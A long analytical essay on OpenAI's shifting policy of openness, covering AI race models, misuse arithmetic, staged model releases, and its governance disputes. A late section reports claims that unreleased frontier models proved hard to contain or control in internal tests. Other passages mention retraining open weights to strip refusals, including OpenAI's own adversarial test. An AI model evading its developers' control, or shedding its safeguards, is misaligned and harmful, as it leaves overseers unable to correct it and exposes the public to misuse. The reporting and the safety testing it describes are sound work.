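Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

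*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. If there are two teams and µ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. If the lead is Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. A leader with a rival close behind takes very few precautions. Putting µ = 1 into the formulas gives these risks:

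| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the risk in the table also rises when teams know more about capabilities.

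"Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are, not shared code, so the result about information is a more direct argument against publishing benchmark scores than against publishing algorithms. Sharing algorithms would probably matter by increasing the number of teams that can compete.

Published papers might also reduce enmity between teams, and the model partly supports OpenAI here. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If publishing raised the number of serious teams from two to five, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk at 50%. That is a large drop for published papers to produce. And a team that believes its rival would dominate the world, as Musk seems to have believed of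 Google, already has high enmity.

The model cannot test the founders' main claim, because it assumes that the first AI decides everything, so other teams never get a chance to contain a bad one.

A newer model contains a better reply to the race objection. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has each laboratory choose how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its odds of a commercial prize, while a catastrophe would wipe out every laboratory's stake. Each one counts only its own share of the danger it adds. It will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by at least

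*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving early and π the prize's share of what the industry stands to win. With Gan's numbers for three laboratories this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule binding all of them it would be *r* alone, or 0.25%, so they would go far more slowly.

In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder. Gan starts with a published scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories, and the model gives 53% with two and 81% with four. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. But if every laboratory published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the same shared frontier. They would slow to the pace of the common rule, taking 69 months to make the progress that racing laboratories make in 18, with a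 6% risk of catastrophe.

On this view, partial openness is the danger. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short: they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and findings reach foreign rivals, which are not part of the model. OpenAI's 2015 plan fell short by design, since anyone could take its work and keep their improvements private.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and falling behind drove players to take risks. If laboratories behave similarly, sharing research with those that are behind might reduce their risk-taking, although a two-player game is very different from running a company with billions of dollars at stake.

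### A thousand malicious users

The race objections are mostly about accidents. Deliberate misuse is a different problem for Altman's claim that the good majority would contain the bad minority. Simple arithmetic shows when that claim holds.

Suppose that a billion people have equally strong AI and one in a million of them, or about a thousand people, is malicious. If each side's strength is the sum of its members' strength, as in a tug-of-war, the attackers would lose. Even if only one in a thousand well-meaning users helped with the defense, they would outnumber the attackers by about a thousand to one.

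A single successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe, as with an engineered plague. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, at least one is practically certain to succeed. To keep the overall risk below 1%, defenders would have to hold each attacker's chance to about one in 100,000, and having more defenders helps only to the extent that it lowers that chance.

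A supporter of wide distribution should compare this risk with that of the alternative. Suppose a sole owner of powerful AI had a 10% chance of using it to do something equally terrible, with nobody able to resist. Spreading the AI would still be safer if each of the thousand attackers had less than about a one-in-9,500 chance of success. That figure treats the attackers' chances as independent, but one good defence may stop everyone who tries the same method. The argument therefore depends on how easy attack is compared with defence, which probably varies a great deal by type of attack.

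Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measured it by comparing what a defender spends with the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. They then asked what happens when both sides spend more, which is roughly the effect widely available AI would have.

Their example from computer security is a system with *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker puts in effort *A* and a defender effort *D*, each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker ends up with this many usable flaws:

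min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding the same ten flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender misses. With two units of effort each, the attacker can expect to find 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 1.6 with eight and zero with ten. More effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

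It does not always hold. In their model of missile defence, the defender never covers every path to the target. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

For software, the founders' optimism may be right in the long run, provided defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The transition could be unpleasant, and worse for some than for others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations whose security lags. Large technology firms can pay for the best defences, but a small hospital might face attackers who use AI long before it has comparable help.

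The founders' argument looks weaker in biology. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that was cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against, and argued that the more independent actors could make it, the more likely its release became. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxins that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. That possibility weakens both Altman's case for many AIs and the hope that one responsible leader could protect everyone after weaker models had spread. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

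The balance also depends on what a developer releases. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) applies the idea to published research, building on earlier work about when disclosure improves security. Publishing does less harm if attackers already know the material, and more good if defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses. Open-source software often meets both conditions. Armies, by contrast, don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders could add little to what they already know about where the mines are.

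It may be a mistake to look for one overall answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the incentive to attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It argues that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours. That seems right as advice to governments, but someone deciding whether to release a particular model still has to guess which side will gain, because nobody can take the model back afterwards.

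### What the critics had not foreseen

In August 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he described himself as neutral on open-weight models and opposed spending political effort on an immediate ban. In a closing note he explained why he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan. They "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained one to become a frontier laboratory. In practice, someone who downloads a model can use it but cannot push it beyond the frontier.

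Alexander's 2015 essay was closer to the truth than this suggests. It crudely predicted scaling by describing superintelligence as a matter of adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons. But it did not account for how much the added computing would cost. Bostrom allowed for this in 2017, when he wrote that shared algorithms would make access to computing power more important.

The cost of compute considerably weakens the story of Dr. Amoral, because a careless person with Dr. Good's plans also needs a data centre, and few people have one. Published research therefore adds fewer serious competitors than the critics feared, and the leaders keep more of the slack that Bostrom and Hoffman wanted them to have. Alexander said the best open-weight models had been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. If closed models proved safe and open ones dangerous, he argued,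 the closed models could be used during those six months to warn people and help them prepare.

The thousand malicious users are not much affected, because they need only a model good enough for their attacks and do not have to advance the frontier. Alexander noted that anyone can retrain downloaded weights to remove a developer's restrictions.

The cost of compute also weakens the case for OpenAI's plan, which depended on there being many AIs of about equal strength. People who have the previous model cannot easily restrain a company that is training the next one.

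## How did OpenAI go from sharing its research to offering access?

OpenAI's founders planned limits on openness before they had released anything. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk about the new non-profit's board, which would consist of the two of them, Sutskever and two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk objected to the corporate structure and the plans for pay, but not to this rule. The rule covered only dangerous technology, and Altman did not suggest also withholding technology because a competitor could use it.

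On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after Scott Alexander published his essay against OpenAI's plan, someone whose name is redacted in the emails sent Musk a link and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour but offered no counter-arguments. He took Alexander's concern to be that someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" could start a hard takeoff, and he concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

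This was narrower than what Altman had told Steven Levy a few weeks earlier, that everyone would be able to use whatever OpenAI built.

In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer to a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI would give away the benefits of its research "in all cases". In another answer in the same draft, he wrote that keeping a bad actor in check requires many agents with similar capabilities. Musk approved both answers with "Sounds good".

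The two answers conflict because the technology OpenAI would most want to withhold as dangerous would probably also be its most capable. Withholding it would leave everyone else with weaker technology, so the agents would no longer have about the same capabilities.

On an early mission page on its website, undated but from a time when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In the same sentence, it ruled out keeping information private "for private benefit". This gives a fairly clear standard for judging OpenAI's later decisions about what to keep private.

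### The Charter

OpenAI was publishing most of its research in 2018, when it released its Charter, a statement of its principles. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in future, and that it would put more emphasis on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. Fortune (2026) found that the mission statements in OpenAI's official filings for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI dropped that line in 2018, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

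The Charter also restored the warning about concentrated power that the founders had cut from their launch announcement. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that would "unduly concentrate power". The Charter gives nobody outside OpenAI a way to enforce this promise, so it protects people only as far as OpenAI keeps it. The Charter also commits OpenAI to distributing the benefits of AGI broadly, but not to giving people access to AGI itself.

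OpenAI also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a good answer to the objection that OpenAI was making a race worse, because a race with fewer teams is usually safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the commitment fits poorly with the distribution argument, because acting on it would have left one fewer independent AGI project and made the leading one stronger.

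### GPT-2, in four steps

OpenAI first withheld a major model for safety reasons in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could continue almost any opening passage with a page or more of coherent prose. On familiar subjects, it produced something reasonable about half the time. OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller version, but not the full model's weights, training code or data.

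OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses of GPT-2. OpenAI linked its decision to withhold the full model to its Charter, which had warned that it expected to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might not be right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

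EFF, a digital-rights group, criticized how OpenAI handled the announcement, regardless of whether it was right to withhold the model. EFF also warned that hinting at dangers without giving evidence was risky. OpenAI gave more evidence as it released larger versions of the model over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Size in parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Possible misuses of the full model |
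| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this quality |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people had discussed misusing the model, but that OpenAI had found no direct misuse. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of OpenAI's first announcement, which had warned about misuse, had prompted the discussions.

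This was reassuring about amateurs but not about skilled groups, which rarely plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and admitted they could not rule out misuse by states.

OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could deceive people. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of GPT-2's better articles. Cornell's readers gave the three larger versions, from smallest to largest, credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point scale, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies,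 showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

The nine months probably made little difference to who could get such a model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich built another but decided not to release it after talking to researchers. By August, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times larger. For a short time, the field came close to meeting Brockman's condition of similar capabilities, because a skilled student could build a model comparable to OpenAI's best language model.

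### Renting out GPT-3

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, its next language model. In June 2020 it offered hosted access through an API instead. It had set up a profit-making arm the year before, and this was its first commercial product. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing:

- *Money.* Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
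- *The cost of running the model.* Large models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could benefit from the weights, and an API would bring them within reach of smaller organisations.
- *Control.* OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications.

The argument about cost is the strongest case for calling hosted access a form of distribution. A small business without suitable computers could not have used GPT-3's weights. But while this explains why OpenAI offered hosting, it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered only hosting. If it had also released the weights, universities and other cloud companies could have run the model, and small businesses would have had several suppliers. OpenAI later described its motives again in a comment to a US government agency, quoting the passages on money and control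 but leaving out the one on cost (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI kept considerable control over what developers built. They had to apply for access and pass a review before releasing a product to the public. OpenAI asked how risky each product was, who would use it and how freely it could generate text, and it cut off customers whose products it judged harmful.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, giving the public hosted access through a website. Far more people could use OpenAI's models because they no longer had to build anything.

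### What the GPT-4 report left out

Until 2023, OpenAI withheld weights but still published papers on how its main language models worked. It stopped publishing those details with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

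One of the main technical results shows how much this left readers unable to learn. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error rate in advance with a formula of the form

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *L* is the error and *C* the compute used for training. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate. This is useful knowledge for anyone planning a large training run. But the chart measures compute in units of GPT-4's own, setting that model to 1, so a rival could learn that the method worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 had needed.

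Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that critics had suggested the company change its name to ClosedAI. The month before, Musk had complained that OpenAI, which he had meant to be an open-source counterweight to Google, had become a closed company effectively controlled by Microsoft. He did not mention that he had agreed, answering "Yup," when Sutskever proposed to stop sharing the science.

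Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to be so open, because it made no sense to open-source something that would eventually be "unbelievably potent". He added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". In 2016, however, he had called open sharing the right policy for a limited time, mainly for recruitment.

He repeated this at Stanford University that April. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever gives the distribution argument for open source, that it prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI. But he also imagined an AI that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, renting the space, hiring the technicians and doing the paperwork. He argued that releasing a model openly would become "obviously irresponsible" somewhere below that level of capability. The interviewer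 then asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that capabilities were still too low for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in "the competitive phase".

### Safety or commerce?

OpenAI's concern about safety was at least partly sincere, and not just a way to protect its products. The founders privately discussed withholding research years before they had anything to sell. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 also fits a safety motive better than a commercial one. It sold no version of the model, accepted considerable ridicule for holding it back, and then released it for free after seeing little misuse.

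Hosted access has also let OpenAI stop some attackers. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, including GPT-4, for cyber operations. If those hackers had held the weights, they could have run the model on their own machines, and OpenAI would never have seen them. OpenAI also argued that frontier capabilities would "eventually proliferate widely", so a developer could use a period of limited access to warn critical infrastructure operators. This is more plausible than claiming that a developer could control those capabilities permanently.

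The evidence that OpenAI had commercial motives comes mostly from its own statements. It listed money first among its reasons in 2020 and cited competition in 2023, and the scientist most closely associated with the safety argument said twice that competition mattered more at the time. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI reported that its study of GPT-4 had found "no significant marginal risk" in helping people create biological threats. It also said that the ease of removing safeguards from open-weight models had limited consequences for now, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. Its decision to keep GPT-4's weights private despite this assessment also suggests a commercial motive.

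Mollman raised a third possibility, legal liability. Artists were already suing three image-generation companies over the use of their work in training, and a description of GPT-4's data might have helped someone sue OpenAI. Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that money and safety were not really separate concerns. By 2017 Sutskever had concluded that a competitive laboratory needed far more computing power than before, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out. On this view, a laboratory that gave everything away would have run out of money and left Google to lead the field. This is a reasonable defence of selling access, but it is less convincing as a defence of secrecy, given OpenAI's promise not to keep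 information private for private benefit. OpenAI could say that income spent on its mission is not a private benefit, but by 2023 it had a for-profit arm and Microsoft as a major backer.

OpenAI's safety plan would eventually have made it less open, as Sutskever's 2016 email anticipated, but competition explains the timing. By Sutskever's account, OpenAI closed its most capable models before they were dangerous enough to require it.

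OpenAI's motive made little difference to the people who depended on the company. A hospital using GPT-4 could not copy the model or learn how to build one, whether OpenAI was worried about terrorists or about competition from Google.

### Open weights again

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched the company's hosted o4-mini on core reasoning tests and ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model could run on a device with 16 gigabytes. The licence let people modify both models for their own purposes.

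OpenAI tested the danger more directly than it had with GPT-2. Before the release, it retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, on specialised biology and cybersecurity data until the model no longer refused harmful requests. Even then, the model did not reach "high" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method. The test is much better evidence than a search of internet forums, because it measures what a determined person could do with the weights before OpenAI releases them.

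The test also limits what this kind of release can achieve. It amounts to the threshold Sutskever proposed in 2023, with open weights for models below a certain capability and hosted access above it. If OpenAI keeps to that, outsiders will be able to keep and run their own copies of its weaker models but will be able to use the strongest only through a hosted service. Brockman told reporters that the company saw open models as "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025).

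OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a policy post published the same day, said the company wanted AI to be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". Altman had used almost the same words ten years earlier in his unpublished draft of the launch announcement. The post also gave a reason that had not appeared in 2015. Open models, it said, would help other countries build AI "on US-led rails" and encourage undecided states to choose "democratic AI" over "autocratic AI".

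"Democratic" here describes the country the AI comes from, which is not one of the four meanings that Seger distinguished. A government could adopt such a model without its citizens having any say in how OpenAI built it. OpenAI called AI models a form of soft power and argued that the country with the most widely adopted models would shape global standards. The release made governments more independent by giving them a model they could run themselves, but OpenAI recommended it partly as a way to extend American influence over them.

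### "Our principles"

In the April 2026 essay that lists democratization first, Altman set the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The table compares what OpenAI promised to distribute in its launch announcement, its Charter and this essay.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers, code and patents, shared with the world | Most research for now, less later; more on safety and policy | No promise |
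| Use of AI | AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible | No promise of access | Access for everyone |
| Benefits | Benefit to humanity as a whole | "Broadly distributed benefits" | "Universal prosperity", perhaps with new economic models |
| Decisions | No promise | Cooperation with other institutions | Key decisions through democratic processes |
| Concentrated power | Not mentioned | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate" it | "Resist" AI's potential to consolidate it |

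Sharing research was central to OpenAI's original plan, but the company later stopped promising it, even as its language about power became stronger. The 2026 column is also the first to include a promise to give the public a share in decisions. The Decoder questioned how that promise could work while AI laboratories were spending millions on political lobbying. Altman mostly left it to governments to work out how to spread the benefits, and OpenAI has separately proposed a public wealth fund.

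In the same essay, Altman called the company's old nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading to "iterative deployment", meaning the release of AI in successive steps so that society can adjust to each one. As far as anyone could observe, the evidence from 2019 supports him on GPT-2 itself. If the worry was misplaced, the obvious lesson would have been to release more weights. The staged release of GPT-2 ended with everyone able to download the full model, but with its hosted products OpenAI has kept the gradual approach and dropped that final step.

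Altman could also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", giving users less freedom so that society could cope better with dangers. Such limits may well be wise, and hosted access makes them easy to impose, but people then keep their new capabilities only as long as OpenAI thinks they should.

Some of the Charter's commitments did not carry over to OpenAI's new principles. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) pointed out that they no longer mention standing aside for a safer project. She also quoted a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. His answer was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring". But a company that trains the most powerful models and rents out their use still keeps control of the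 models themselves.

heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that OpenAI had itself become one of the industry's most powerful companies, with close ties to large investors and a need for enormous computing power. The commitment against concentrated power might therefore be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. Altman defended the spending on computing as a way to make AI cheap and abundant. He may be right, and a very large supplier is often cheaper than several small ones, but that is a reason to expect concentration.

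OpenAI has spread the use of AI widely. It reported 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published that September, put the figure at 1.2 billion. But the founders wanted many people to have AI so that no one company would dominate, and these users all depend on the same company. Earlier in the year, OpenAI called ChatGPT "the overwhelming leader in consumer AI", with six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest app.

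These numbers give some support to The Decoder's criticism that OpenAI can stay a central provider while presenting wide access as decentralization, but they do not show that customers are unable to leave. OpenAI reached a billion users later than it first expected because of growing competition, according to US media reports cited by CTV News. Users who dislike ChatGPT can switch to a rival, which limits OpenAI's power over them but does not make them equal to the companies that own the models.

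### Models that stay inside the companies

Access also became less equal as laboratories developed models they did not offer to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who said that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they had released. The sources said these models had proved hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of their abilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

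Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

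Safety is a more convincing reason for withholding models here than it was for GPT-4. A company that cannot sell its best product gives up income, and the employees feared that executives would put profit first and release too much. Commercial motives remain, since a laboratory can still use a powerful private model for its own research. But Sutskever predicted in 2023 that safety would one day be the obvious reason not to share, and by these accounts many of the people building the models believed that day had come.

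It is also close to the situation the founders said they wanted to prevent. In 2015 Altman feared a single AI far stronger than everyone else's, with nothing to counteract it. In 2026 at least two companies had such models, so neither had a monopoly, but more than a billion people were using systems much weaker than the ones these companies used internally. Releasing the stronger models would narrow that gap, but if the employees are right, it would also put AI that its makers cannot control into general use. Mills reported that some see a compromise in which the leading companies keep frontier AI internal and provide outsiders with products based on it, in fields such as science and mathematics. That would be nearly the arrangement Sutskever described in January 2016, in which everyone benefits from AI but only its builders have access to the AI itself.

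## Who was to control OpenAI itself?

If OpenAI built powerful AI, it would be the single owner that advocates of distribution warn against until it gave that AI away. The people who ran OpenAI would decide when, or whether, to do so.

Altman's June 2015 plan relied on carefully choosing the five people who would control OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gives his list: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Altman himself. He included two safeguards. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and whoever ran the research team probably should not sit on the governing board. But the board he planned that November included Sutskever, the head of research. Altman also did not say who could remove any of the five or who would choose their successors.

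### The 2017 negotiations

OpenAI's need for money reopened the question of who would control it. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than donors were giving. He also wanted the laboratory to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. With enough capital, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A laboratory with that ambition was not planning to be one of many equals, so who controlled it mattered a great deal.

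Musk and the others agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Brockman outlined three stages to Musk: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and eventually a "Government project", with two question marks in place of a date. The negotiations that followed were about the second stage.

According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60%. OpenAI also says Musk told the others that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. In a later post, OpenAI added that he had told them he needed full control because he had "been burned by not having it".

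Musk's email of 13 September is more moderate than OpenAI's summary. OpenAI quotes him as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His sentence continues, "but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors, with three more seats for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He expected the board to grow to 12 members, or 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". At that size he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

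| Size of board | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three seats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 56% |

Musk's majority would have ended as soon as an eighth director joined. But he proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the directors agreed, so any two directors could block a newcomer. Musk's appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and so kept his majority, for as long as he liked. The other founders would have had the same veto, but using it would only have preserved his majority.

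Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had realised their mistake the day before, while considering their final commitment. They had been careless in thinking about "the implications of control for the world", because it had seemed hubristic to think seriously about succeeding. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he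 said he hated the job.

They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they told Musk it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when another structure could avoid that possibility. Musk had apparently argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual in it.

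This was a better treatment of the problem than anything the founders had written in 2015, because it applied the distribution argument to OpenAI itself and focused on what Musk would be able to do rather than what he intended at the time. But it did not describe the other structure.

The same email also questioned Altman. OpenAI published the email in full, but its summary of the dispute leaves this part out. Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with acting as a counterbalance to Musk and standing his ground on control, but wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They did not understand why he, too, wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

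OpenAI says that it rejected Musk's terms, but the emails show a slightly more complicated story. Sutskever and Brockman asked all four men to meet that day and work through the concerns, and Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he replied. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

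Musk then suggested moving OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Early in 2018 he endorsed an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". This would have paid for the computers, but Tesla had its own shareholders and Musk ran it. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

### A non-profit in charge of a company

OpenAI still needed the money. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit, whose investors could earn returns only up to a fixed limit. The non-profit's board governed the new company, so it kept formal control while investors gained only a share of the profits. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance. According to OpenAI, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

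In November 2023 the board used its most important power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. As Fan and Nguyen recount, it had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman was not part of the meeting at which the other four dismissed Altman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job.

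On paper, the arrangement had worked, since a non-profit board with a duty to the mission had removed the head of a very valuable company without asking its investors. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes.

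After 2023, Musk's remark about the freedom to leave looks more convincing than Sutskever and Brockman's reply. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, so anyone the staff would follow out of the company could overrule the board. But Musk had offered the freedom to leave as protection against a chief executive, and the staff used it to restore one.

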